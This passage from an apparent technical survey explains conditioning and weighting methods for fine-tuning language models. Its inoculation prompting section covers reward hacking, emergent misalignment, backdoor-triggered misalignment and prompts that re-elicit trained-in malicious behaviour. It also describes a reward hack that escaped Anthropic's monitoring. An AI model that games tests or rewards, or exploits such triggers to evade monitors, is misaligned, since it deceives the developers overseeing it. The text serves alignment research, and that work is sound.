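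Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) tackled these rare combinations in *Rewards-in-Context*. They used existing reward models to score each answer for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They rescaled each quality's scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, wrote them into the prompt to one decimal place, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with the usual SFT loss.

They then had the model write 20,000 new answers. Each prompt requested the maximum score for every quality except one, which got a random score. They discarded an answer only if it fell below a threshold on every quality, and trained on the rest with their measured scores. They wanted to add examples near the Pareto front, the set of results where no quality can improve without another getting worse.

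Users of Rewards-in-Context state how much they care about each quality, and a formula turns these weights into scores to request. Suppose two scores both range from −2 to 2. The obvious formula makes each request proportional to its weight, so a user with equal weights would request 0 and 0, an average answer on both counts. Yang and colleagues request the maximum for any quality with at least an equal share of the weight and lower only the others:

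| Weights | Proportional request | Rewards-in-Context request |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.8 and −0.8 | 2 and 0.4 |
| 1 and 0 | 2 and −2 | 2 and −2 |

This formula gave better trade-offs than the proportional one. The researchers also compared Rewards-in-Context with two methods based on PPO. One trains a separate model for each set of weights, and the other, Rewarded Soups, trains one model per quality and averages the models' parameters. Rewards-in-Context generally achieved more of one quality for a given amount of the other, both for helpfulness against harmlessness and for helpfulness against humour. Fine-tuning on the original data alone gave a good range of trade-offs, and the new samples improved it.

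Rewards-in-Context also needed much less compute. It took 104 GPU hours with one round of new samples and 153 with two, while Rewarded Soups took 623 and training separate PPO models for five sets of weights took 1,477. The saving is smaller for a developer who needs only one set of weights, since a single PPO model took about 295 hours.

For these results, reward models both labelled the training data and graded the output, and no people compared the answers. The methods also started from different models. Both PPO methods began with an SFT model that, on a summarization task, was less faithful to the original posts than the base model. Yang and colleagues suggest that their method did better on this task partly because it kept the base model's faithfulness, so some of its lead may come from skipping the SFT stage.

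### Scores in the prompt and a separate control channel

SteerLM's scores are ordinary text in the same input as the user's words, so the rest of the prompt can weaken their effect. In *Steerable by Design* (November 2026), Castillo, Liu and colleagues pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, with a separate channel for control. One part of the network reads a list of features that the next stretch of text should have or avoid. The part that writes the text can read this channel but can't change it. The design follows Korbak and colleagues' finding that labels work better when introduced early in training.

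For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an existing model of similar size, in the style of SteerLM. Each prompt listed up to four features with levels from 0 to 10. These features described what the text was about rather than its quality, so the experiment tests SteerLM's format but not its use for preferences. A language model graded answers from 0 to 2 on how clearly they expressed a requested concept, how well they followed the user's instruction and how fluent they were.

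| Model and form of control | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle, features derived from example texts | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| Mancelle, features chosen by a trained encoder | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Mancelle, features matched to a description | 1.10 | 1.74 | 0.83 |
| Pythia, SteerLM-style SFT | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 |
| Pythia, SFT with a written instruction | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |

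The separate channel steered most strongly when it had example texts of the concept, but SteerLM-style SFT had only a one-sentence description. The fairest comparison is therefore with the third row, where Mancelle's features came from the same kind of matching. In that row, the two methods steered about equally strongly, and the SteerLM-style model was more fluent and followed instructions better. A plain written instruction steered more strongly than either, although Castillo and colleagues note that it had an advantage because its wording followed the same template in training and testing.

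The separate channel had an advantage when text in the prompt conflicted with the requested concept. Mancelle kept most of its steering effect in these tests. The SteerLM-style labels weakened more, losing most of their effect in the hardest tests.

Mancelle differs from the Pythia model in architecture and pretraining data as well as in when the labels were introduced, so the comparison can't show whether its robustness comes from the separate channel or from introducing the labels early. Mancelle also scored 35.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly below the 38.6% Pythia scored before it was trained on the steering data. The researchers attribute the lower score to repeating their pretraining data nearly ten times. A developer also has to pretrain such a model from scratch, which is a larger practical obstacle, whereas SteerLM can start from any existing base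 model.

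## Labelling answers by their source: OpenChat

SteerLM needs ratings for every answer, either from people or from a scorer trained on people's ratings. Many public datasets have no ratings, but we often know which model wrote each answer. In *OpenChat*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used that model's name as the label.

OpenChat's training data came from ShareGPT, about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users shared. GPT-4 wrote the answers in about 6,000 of them, and the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the rest. Plain SFT on all the conversations would produce a model that mostly imitates GPT-3.5, but keeping only GPT-4's would discard more than 90% of the data.

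Jiang and colleagues call this kind of label an inductive bias because it is based on an assumption that people prefer GPT-4's answers, not on anyone's feedback. To check the assumption, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 give a score out of ten to each of 128 conversations from each source. GPT-4's conversations scored higher overall, though GPT-4 was scoring its own answers.

### Two role names and two weights

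In a chat model's input, each turn usually starts with a role name, such as "User" or "Assistant". Wang and colleagues changed these names to identify the source of each conversation. Conversations from GPT-4 used "GPT4 User" and "GPT4 Assistant", and those from GPT-3.5 used "GPT3 User" and "GPT3 Assistant". At inference, the developer always uses the GPT4 names.

The label has to appear in every turn. When the researchers stated the source only at the start of a conversation, the model did much worse, perhaps because early instructions have less influence as the conversation grows. Later versions kept the labels. The prompt format for the model that OpenChat (2024) trained from Llama 3 8B uses the names "GPT4 Correct User" and "GPT4 Correct Assistant", and users of OpenChat 3.5 could select a separate "Code" condition for programming.

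The second part of the method is a weight for each source, w_c, which multiplies the SFT loss:

L = −w_c log p(y | x, c)

The weight is 1 for GPT-4's answers and 0.1 for GPT-3.5's. Suppose GPT-4 wrote "It is Canberra." and GPT-3.5 wrote "It is Sydney." Early in training, when the role names make little difference, the losses might be 2.63 and 1.71, as in the earlier example. Plain SFT adds them to get 4.34. The weighted loss is 1 × 2.63 + 0.1 × 1.71, or 2.80. The weighting makes the second answer push the model towards "Sydney" a tenth as strongly as in plain SFT.

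The 6,000 conversations with a weight of 1 have a total weight of 6,000, and the 64,000 GPT-3.5 conversations with a weight of 0.1 have a total weight of 6,400. The two sources therefore have roughly equal influence, whereas without the weights GPT-3.5 would have 91% of it.

### Deriving the weighted loss

Wang and colleagues call their method conditioned reinforcement learning fine-tuning, or C-RLFT, although the training is entirely supervised. The name comes from the objective they start with, which is to maximise

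E[ r_c(x, y) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_c )

The reward r_c is 1 for GPT-4's answers and a smaller number α for GPT-3.5's. The objective is RLHF's, except that the reference is π_c, the distribution of answers from source c in the data, rather than the model before training. Wang and colleagues argue that even GPT-3.5's answers are probably better than the pretrained model's, and that π_c also carries information about the source.

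The best solution has the same form as in the derivation of DPO:

π*(y | x, c) = π_c(y | x, c) · exp( r_c / β ) / Z(x, c)

Training should bring the model close to π*, which means maximising the average of log π(y | x, c) over answers drawn from π*. The dataset contains answers drawn from π_c instead, so each one needs the weight π* / π_c, or exp(r_c / β) / Z(x, c). Wang and colleagues leave out Z and arrive at

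L = −exp( r_c / β ) log π(y | x, c)

The ratio between the two weights is exp((1 − α) / β). A ratio of ten requires (1 − α) / β to be about 2.3, for example with α = 0 and β = 0.43. The researchers set the weights directly to 1 and 0.1 instead of computing them from α and β.

Leaving out Z changes the result. The reward depends only on the source, which is part of the input, so every answer to a given input has the same reward. Z(x, c) therefore equals exp(r_c / β), and the exact weight is 1 for both sources. With Z included, the derivation gives conditional SFT without weights.

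Weighting GPT-4's answers by 1 and GPT-3.5's by 0.1 would not change what a perfectly fitted model learns, which is one distribution for each set of role names. The weights can still help a real model, because it uses the same network for both distributions, and a smaller weight on GPT-3.5's answers can help it fit GPT-4's more closely.

### Reward-weighted regression

Without the role names, OpenChat's loss is a case of reward-weighted regression, a method from robotics. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, trained simulated robot arms to follow a path. The arms tried slightly random movements, and the algorithm then fitted the controller to those movements, giving more weight to the ones that earned more reward. In the notation for language models, the loss is

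L = −Σ u(r_i) log p(y_i | x_i)

where u turns each reward into a weight that is never negative. The choice of u matters. In a simple example, Peters and Schaal made learning four times as fast by adapting u during training.

Plain SFT gives every answer a weight of 1, and filtering gives rejected answers a weight of 0. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses this framework to connect SFT with reinforcement learning. According to the paper, SFT on correct answers maximises a lower bound on the expected reward, but the bound loosens as the model moves away from the reference model.

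Other versions use finer weights. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* (2025) describes a loss that weights each of several answers to the same prompt by exp(A / τ), with the weights rescaled to sum to one. A measures how good an answer is relative to the others, and a lower τ concentrates the weight on the best. Even a small positive weight trains the model to imitate an answer, and the method includes a separate penalty to make wrong answers less likely.

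If training weights each answer by g, its chance of earning a good label, a perfectly fitted model ends up with the same distribution as it would after a "good" token. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that repeating this update leads to the best behaviour among the options the initial model gives some probability. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, seven rounds would raise the average chance of a good label from 0.43 to 0.89, close to the maximum of 0.9. OpenChat performs only one round, on fixed data.

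### Weighting compared with labelling

Weighting gives poor answers a smaller share of the single distribution the model learns, while labelling keeps them as a separate mode that the developer doesn't request. If the mix of sources were the same for every prompt, a perfectly fitted model would write like GPT-4 9% of the time after plain SFT and 48% of the time with OpenChat's weights. If trained with role names, it would write like GPT-4 every time the prompt used the GPT-4 role name, whatever the weights.

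*Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) derives both weighting by reward and conditioning on reward from one objective. The optimal solution multiplies the probability of each combination of behaviour and reward by exp(r / β). A model that isn't given the reward has to learn this factor through weights on its training examples. If the model receives the reward as an input, the factor is the same for every behaviour with that reward, so it cancels out and leaves ordinary SFT. The factor then affects only which reward to request. OpenChat's weights cancel for the same reason.

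Weighting also reduces the effective amount of data, as Kumar and colleagues point out. A standard estimate of the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², which gives about 23,000 for OpenChat's 70,000 conversations. Labelling avoids this loss, though Kumar and colleagues got substantially better results in simulated control tasks when they added weights to a model that already used labels. Weights alone did poorly in Korbak and colleagues' pretraining experiments.

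### Results without the role names or the weights

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B and tested it on three sets of questions. GPT-4 judged its answers against those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on AlpacaEval, and against GPT-3.5's on MT-bench and Vicuna-bench. A tie counted as half a win.

OpenChat's average win rate was 77.3%, compared with 74.4% for Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, whose training included RLHF with about 2.9 million preference examples. This is a good result for a method that uses no preference labels, although Llama 2 Chat did slightly better on Vicuna-bench.

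The researchers also removed parts of the method:

| Training | AlpacaEval | MT-bench | Vicuna-bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role names and weights | 89.5 | 57.5 | 85.0 | 77.3 |
| Role names only | 89.1 | 52.8 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Weights only | 79.1 | 38.1 | 64.4 | 60.5 |
| Plain SFT on all conversations | 78.6 | 33.1 | 46.3 | 52.7 |
| SFT on GPT-4's conversations only | 85.8 | 33.4 | 84.4 | 67.9 |
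| SFT on GPT-3.5's conversations only | 76.5 | 16.9 | 35.0 | 42.8 |

Removing the role names lowered performance by 16.8 points, while removing the weights lowered it by only 3.3, as the derivation would suggest. The benefit of the weights is also less certain, because the 4.7 points on MT-bench amount to only seven or eight answers out of 160.

The table compares labelling with filtering, which the SteerLM experiments did not. Training on everything with role names gave an average of 74.0, compared with 67.9 for training on GPT-4's conversations alone. (The paper gives the second average as 64.5, which doesn't match its three scores. It would match if the Vicuna-bench score were 74.4 instead of 84.4, so either that score or the average is probably a misprint.) Either way, most of the advantage came from MT-bench, possibly because 6,000 conversations are too few to teach a model to handle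 that benchmark's follow-up questions.

The model learned to separate its two modes. When the researchers used the GPT3 role names at inference, its answers became substantially worse. They also retrained it after removing up to 40% of the data from one source. Performance fell only modestly, but it fell more when they removed GPT-4's conversations, even though there were far fewer of them.

### Quality or GPT-4's style

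The GPT4 role names indicate which source the model should imitate, and the sources differ in more than answer quality. GPT-4 may also format its answers differently or write at a different length. The questions may differ too, since people paying for GPT-4 in 2023 probably used it for harder tasks. SFT cannot separate these differences from the ones people care about. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that judging quality by source may be too simple and suggest giving each answer its own reward.

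An earlier paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers learned its fluent and confident manner but were less factual. Human raters still judged them favourably. The models also became less toxic, so some of what they copied was useful.

Using GPT-4 as the judge makes the problem worse. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then used those three source models as judges. For each pair of judges, they measured how far a judge's win rate for its own student (the small model trained on its answers) exceeded the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If each judge gave its own student 60% and the other judge gave that student 40%, the score would be 20%. GPT-4o and Gemini scored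 23.6% or 27.9%, depending on the small model. The scores for GPT-4o and Llama were close to zero, so the bias depends on the pair of judges.

This bias could exaggerate the benefit of OpenChat's role names, which make the model write more like its judge. It matters less in the comparison with SFT on GPT-4's conversations, because both models imitate GPT-4. Wang and colleagues also repeated AlpacaEval with GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 as judges, and OpenChat remained the best open model of its size. GPT-3.5 had written most of the training data, but Claude 2 had written none of it, so the result doesn't depend entirely on GPT-4's scoring. Different judges may still favour the same style.

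Tests with definite answers avoid this problem, and OpenChat's gain on them was small. On AGIEval, a collection of multiple-choice questions from exams such as the SAT, OpenChat averaged 36.4% and the pretrained Llama 2 averaged 35.0%. The other fine-tuned models scored below the pretrained one. Wang and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 Chat's lower score could be a sign of forgetting. But its score on the SAT English questions fell from 65.5% before fine-tuning to 25.7%, about what guessing would give, so it may have failed to answer in the expected format.

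Source can nevertheless be a useful guide to quality. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs by assuming that a larger model's answer is better than a smaller one's. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO to prefer its own answers to those of a related 3-billion-parameter model. Its average score on eight tests, including mathematics and coding, rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. The changes are small, but most of the tests check correctness, not style. Both models answered the same prompts, so differences in the questions cannot explain the result. A developer with access to both of OpenChat's source models could remove that part of its confound by giving them the same prompts.

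Even with matched prompts, a model can learn the wrong difference between answers. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues used DPO to train a model to prefer answers with three bold section headings over answers with two. The model went from writing about six headings per answer to writing 81, turning almost every word into a heading.

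## Requesting the unwanted behaviour in training prompts: inoculation prompting

OpenChat and the other labelling methods described so far request the best kind of answer when people use the model. In inoculation prompting, the developer instead takes training examples that show an unwanted behaviour and adds to each prompt an instruction asking for that behaviour. The developer trains on these examples with the usual SFT loss, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

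Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in October 2025 in separate papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*. The two groups adopted the same name after discovering that they were testing the same idea.

Unlike training with good and bad tokens, inoculation doesn't require sorting the data if every example has the flaw, since all the examples can carry the same instruction. The prompt also needs no label when the model is used. But the developer has to know what the flaw is to describe it. The method also depends more on how training generalises, because if every training answer has the flaw, the data contain no example of the behaviour the developer wants, and that behaviour has to come from what the model could do before fine-tuning.

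### How asking for a flaw can prevent it

Suppose a developer has a set of programming answers that cheat by returning the value a test expects. One example might look like this:

| Part | In training | At use |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a function that adds up a list of numbers | The same |
| Test shown in the prompt | total([1, 2, 3]) returns 6 | The same |
| Added instruction | Pass only this test and fail on other inputs | None |
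| Answer | return 6 | return sum(numbers), if inoculation works |

Before training, the model might give "6" after "return" a probability of 0.01 without the added instruction (a loss of 4.61) and 0.9 with it (a loss of 0.11). The gradient raises the token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, so the push towards cheating is about a tenth as strong with the instruction. Tan and colleagues describe such data as less surprising to the model, which leaves less pressure to change its behaviour in general. The model can still learn other things from the answer, such as Python syntax.

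Wichers and colleagues turn this idea into a rough formula. If T is how often the model shows the flaw, then

T_after = T_before + k (T_data − T_prompted)

T_before and T_after are the rates of the unwanted behaviour with an ordinary prompt before and after training, T_data is its rate in the training answers, and T_prompted is its rate when the untrained model receives the instruction. The factor k is the share of the change learned under the instruction that carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose every training answer cheats, the model cheats on 5% of ordinary prompts before training, and k is 0.9. With an instruction that makes the untrained model cheat 80% of the time, the trained model would cheat on 23% of ordinary prompts, compared with 86% if the instruction makes the untrained model cheat only 10% of the time.

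The same formula applies to wanted skills, so a good instruction should bring out the flaw without bringing out the skill. Wichers and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4.1 mini on answers with two traits. When the answers were playful and brief and the training prompts asked for brevity, the model learned nearly all the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. When the answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also prevented the model from learning empathy, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic. Across 32 combinations of traits and instructions, k was usually close to 1.

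### Tests on small models

Wichers and colleagues ran their main experiments on four datasets, each of which taught a useful skill along with a flaw:

| Model | Skill | Flaw in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B and Mixtral | Writing Python | Code that returns only the value in the visible test |
| Llama 3 8B | Rating restaurant reviews from 0 to 4 | Reviews that mention ambiance always get a 3 or 4, others a 0 to 2 |
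| Gemma 2B | Finding greatest common divisors | The assistant always praises the user and agrees |
| Qwen 2 7B | Writing persuasive replies on Reddit | The replies are also abusive |

The main baseline was a model trained on unmodified prompts and given a safety instruction, such as a request for a general solution, only at use. On the programming task, all four inoculation instructions beat this baseline with Qwen. Two of them led to more correct programs than the original model produced, although every training answer was a cheating solution. The best instruction for restaurant reviews recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading data. On Reddit, four of five instructions reduced abuse compared with the baseline, and the replies became slightly more persuasive.

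The method was less reliable against sycophancy. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but changing "behave" to "respond" made it much less effective. Instructions asking for praise reduced praise but usually left the model agreeing with wrong answers. Most of the successful instructions also slightly reduced accuracy on the mathematics task.

In a later replication, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) fine-tuned three larger models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B. They used stratified inoculation, a variant from *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) that adds some clean examples containing neither the flaw nor a request for it. After SFT without inoculation, the models wrote code that cheated on 87% to 99% of new problems. With stratified inoculation, the rate was 5% or 6%, and 60% to 67% of programs were correct. The clean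 examples probably account for part of this improvement.

The results on the other two tasks replicated less well. Qwen's rate of agreeing with wrong answers fell from 29.8% to 17.7%, but OLMo's barely changed. On Reddit replies, the average abuse score, out of 100, fell from 24.7 to 18.2 for Qwen but rose from 8.8 to 20.3 for OLMo.

### Spanish, capitals and malice

Tan and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-4.1. In their simplest experiment, they rewrote answers to mathematics problems in Spanish, all in capital letters. After training with "You always speak in Spanish" in the prompt, the model almost never used Spanish for ordinary requests but still often wrote in capitals. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model often used Spanish but almost never wrote in capitals.

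Inoculation sometimes weakened the wanted trait. The instruction to speak Spanish made GPT-4.1 learn to write in capitals less well. In a replication with Qwen2.5-7B, the model inoculated against Spanish wrote capitalised English in 35% of its answers under one ordinary system prompt and 75% under another. The model inoculated against capitals wrote normal Spanish in 100% and 96% of its answers under the same prompts.

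They also tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced such answers for three datasets. The models still showed the narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, probably because the instruction described malice and not bad programming. A developer who also wanted secure code would need a different instruction or better data.

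In another experiment, 6,000 of 12,000 training examples contained insecure code and a secret trigger in the user's message. Tan and colleagues prevented the trigger from causing misalignment by stating in the training prompts that the assistant was evil only if the user's message contained an unusual token. They didn't need to know what the token was or which examples contained it. Calling the assistant evil without mentioning a token was much less effective here.

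### Whether the meaning of the instruction matters

If the proposed mechanism is right, instructions that bring out a flaw more strongly before training should also prevent it better when used during training. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between the two effects of 0.90 for restaurant reviews, 0.69 for Reddit replies, and 0.57 for both sycophancy and Mixtral's code. Developers can therefore test candidate instructions on the untrained model and choose one without training a model for each. But the comparison included neutral and irrelevant instructions, so part of the correlation may reflect only the difference between relevant and irrelevant wording.

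Qwen 2 is an exception, because inoculation worked even though none of the instructions made it cheat before training. They may have failed because it was a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also found that prompts meant to elicit harmful advice or broader misalignment often failed to do so before training. Inoculation may work as long as the model connects the instruction with the behaviour early in training, which would be easier when the instruction describes the behaviour.

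A two-stage experiment by Tan and colleagues provides better evidence for the mechanism. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when the prompt said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it said "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers with "You are Alice" in the prompt, and it still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the same training made the model answer in German as Bob too, so the difference must come from what the model had already learned about Alice. A similar experiment with capital letters gave a weaker effect.

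Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that part of the benefit has a simpler cause: if every training prompt contains the same text, a model may associate everything it learns with that text, regardless of its meaning. Removing the text then weakens all the learned behaviour, including what the developer wanted. In the formula above, this would mean a low k. Riché and Warncke examined seven setups and concluded that researchers can misinterpret results if they don't control for the change in prompt between training and testing.

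This can't be the whole explanation. In Wichers and colleagues' experiments, irrelevant instructions such as "Do not write any code in C#" did much worse than relevant ones. Tan and colleagues also tried a placebo that closely resembled a successful instruction but did not mention faulty code, and it failed to prevent misalignment. Still, the criticism helps explain why inoculation sometimes weakens wanted traits. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) reports that inoculation suppressed co-occurring traits more when the loss was computed on the prompt's tokens as well as the answer's.

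### Use at Anthropic

In late 2025, Anthropic tested inoculation against reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task, for example by tampering with tests. Its models had learned to hack rewards during reinforcement learning and had become misaligned in other ways as a result. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced this broader misalignment by 75% to 90% and said it had begun using the method to train Claude.

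These results don't transfer directly to SFT. In Anthropic's main experiment, the model wrote its own answers with the instruction already in the prompt. Anthropic also edited the prompts of existing episodes to permit cheating, then ran SFT on those episodes. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the resulting model was still misaligned, especially in tests where it acted as an agent.

In 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 stated that the company used inoculation in its "highest-risk settings". For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described inoculation as a backup, used alongside checks on the training tasks and monitoring of the model's behaviour. But in a test of the monitoring system, Anthropic found that one reward hack escaped detection because the inoculation prompt described the hack as allowed.

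### When the behaviour returns

A model trained with inoculation prompting still learns the unwanted behaviour, such as cheating, as does a model trained with a "bad" token, a low reward token or a high toxicity score. But an inoculation prompt is usually in plain English, so users can type it, and other prompts may trigger the behaviour by accident.

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on five sets of harmful advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction.

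Misalignment triggered by harmless prompts is more worrying, because a model that misbehaves when asked to be evil might only be complying. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 with the same instruction while training it on insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers under prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not do this under the same prompts. Tan and colleagues had already found that even "You write secure code" could bring the misalignment back.

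In one experiment, inoculation made the unwanted behaviour more frequent when the prompt included the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the same formatting as those 90 examples. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten said this at most 1% of the time without the instruction, but the rate was close to 100% with it. Telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the behaviour. With a different training instruction, the behaviour disappeared in every run and returned only under prompts very close to that instruction.

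A model's internal activity can predict which prompts will bring back the unwanted behaviour better than the prompts' text can. Kwon and colleagues compared the model's internal activity under each test prompt with its average activity on the training examples. For misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how often the behaviour returned, compared with 0.67 for similarity of meaning between the texts. For capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. Developers could use this measure to look for triggers before release, but they would still need to think of prompts to test.

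Other results suggest that inoculation doesn't always make models more likely to comply with requests for the unwanted behaviour. Wichers and colleagues gave their trained models explicit requests of this kind. Compared with ordinary SFT, inoculation increased compliance in two of six models, made no significant difference in three, and reduced abuse in the Reddit model.

A comparison with the original model is also necessary, because many models will write bad code if asked. The table shows how often Africa and Holmes's models cheated on programming tasks when the prompt contained the inoculation instruction or a close variant:

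| Training | Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 96.9% | 40.1% |
| SFT without inoculation | 96.1% | 97.5% | 93.6% |
| Stratified inoculation | 75.6% | 80.1% | 80.9% |

Gemma already cheated almost every time when asked, so its 80.1% is not evidence of a hidden new tendency. Training with inoculation roughly doubled how often Qwen and OLMo cheated when asked, so the objection is correct for those two models. But ordinary SFT was worse because it made them cheat without being asked.

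The problem can also arise when nobody has deliberately labelled the data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations, with no inoculation. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under ordinary prompts, but 22.3% of the time when asked to format its answer as a Python string, because the coding format had acted as a label. An accidental label like this is easy to miss, whereas a developer who inoculates knows the intended label and can test it.

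### Narrowing or removing the trigger

Training on answers the model itself wrote under the instruction can reduce the problem, since these are closer to what the instruction would already produce. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When they repeated the training instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on Qwen's. Training on its own answers also stopped harmless and opposite prompts from triggering any misalignment. The same change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

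Including written reasoning in the training answers may also help. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the training instruction was 18.4% after training on Qwen's ordinary answers and 3.1% after training on answers with reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning explains the bad answer as a longer instruction would. But when they removed the reasoning from those same answers, the rate was 6.3%, so most of the improvement came from something else, possibly the format.

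Plain inoculation never shows the model what to do without the instruction, a more basic weakness that clean examples address. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, these examples come with neutral prompts, unrelated statements and prompts that contradict the instruction. Adding them makes inoculation more like training with good and bad labels, and requires some good answers. The original trigger remains, however. In most of Africa and Holmes's tests on emergent misalignment, typing the English instruction still produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time.

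Africa and Holmes therefore replaced the English instruction with a new token that users can't type. They first trained only the token's embeddings, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the flaw, to give it a meaning. They then used the token as the whole inoculation prompt and deleted it before deployment, as Lu and colleagues had suggested for Quark's low-reward tokens.

With Qwen trained on reckless sports advice, this reduced misaligned answers to the typed English instruction from 32% to 0.1%. On the programming task, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo cheated 29.7%, 73.7% and 10.4% of the time when asked to, less often than before any training. Teaching the token a meaning was important because, when Africa and Holmes skipped that step, typed text that looked like the token's name could bring back the reckless advice.

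The method failed on sycophancy and abusive replies, and OLMo lost some of the wanted behaviour on other tasks. Africa and Holmes also used the models' weights to search automatically for prompts that would restore the reckless advice. They succeeded almost fully with Gemma and about halfway with OLMo, but not with Qwen.

A more drastic method, GRAFT, stores what the model learns from flagged examples in separate parameters and deletes those parameters before deployment. Gemma then cheated on 2.4% of programming tasks when asked to, but it solved only 32.3% correctly, compared with 62.8% after training with the removable token. The deletion apparently removed much of what the model had learned about programming from those examples, along with the cheating.

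## Penalising unwanted text: unlikelihood and CRINGE

The methods described so far put judgments into the model's input. The simplest way to put them into the loss instead is to add a term that lowers the probability of tokens that a person or program has marked as unwanted. These marks can come from thumbs-down ratings or a collection of known mistakes.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced the usual form of this penalty. For each unwanted token c, they add the following term to the SFT loss, multiplied by a weight λ:

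L_UL = −log( 1 − p(c | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)) )

The term is close to zero when the token is unlikely and grows as the token becomes more likely. It is 0.22 at a probability of 0.2 and 2.30 at a probability of 0.9.

### Where the freed probability goes

A language model computes a raw score z for every token and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Raising z_c increases p_c at a rate of p_c(1 − p_c), while raising another token's score z_j reduces p_c at a rate of p_c p_j. Dividing both by 1 − p_c, which comes from the logarithm, gives the gradients of the penalty:

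∂L_UL / ∂z_c = p_c

∂L_UL / ∂z_j = −p_c · p_j / (1 − p_c)

Training therefore lowers the unwanted token's score with a strength equal to the token's probability, p_c. The push weakens as the token becomes rarer, from 0.9 at a probability of 0.9 to 0.01 at a probability of 0.01.

A more obvious penalty is to minimise log p_c, the reverse of SFT. The gradient on the unwanted token's logit then has magnitude 1 − p_c, which approaches its maximum as p_c approaches zero. Because this loss has no lower limit, training can keep pushing down a token the model would never write, even when this makes the rest of the objective worse.

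The second gradient shows that the other tokens' scores rise in proportion to their share of the remaining probability, whether or not those tokens are good. Suppose that after "It is" the model gives the probabilities below and a developer penalises "Sydney". The last column shows the result of adding the pushes directly to the scores.

| Next token | Before | Push on the score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
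| Sydney | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.33 |
| Melbourne | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.35 |
| Canberra | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.06 |

"Melbourne", which is just as wrong, is now the most likely token. It held half of the probability not assigned to "Sydney" but received 58% of what "Sydney" lost, because the penalty raises the other tokens' scores in proportion to their probabilities, which favours tokens that are already ahead. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a stronger version of this effect in training that directly minimises log p. Most of the freed probability goes to whichever output was already the most likely, and the effect gets worse as the penalised token becomes less likely.

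This can help if the model's other candidates are good. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on wrong answers alone worked well for reasoning problems, because it moved probability to plausible alternatives the model already favoured.

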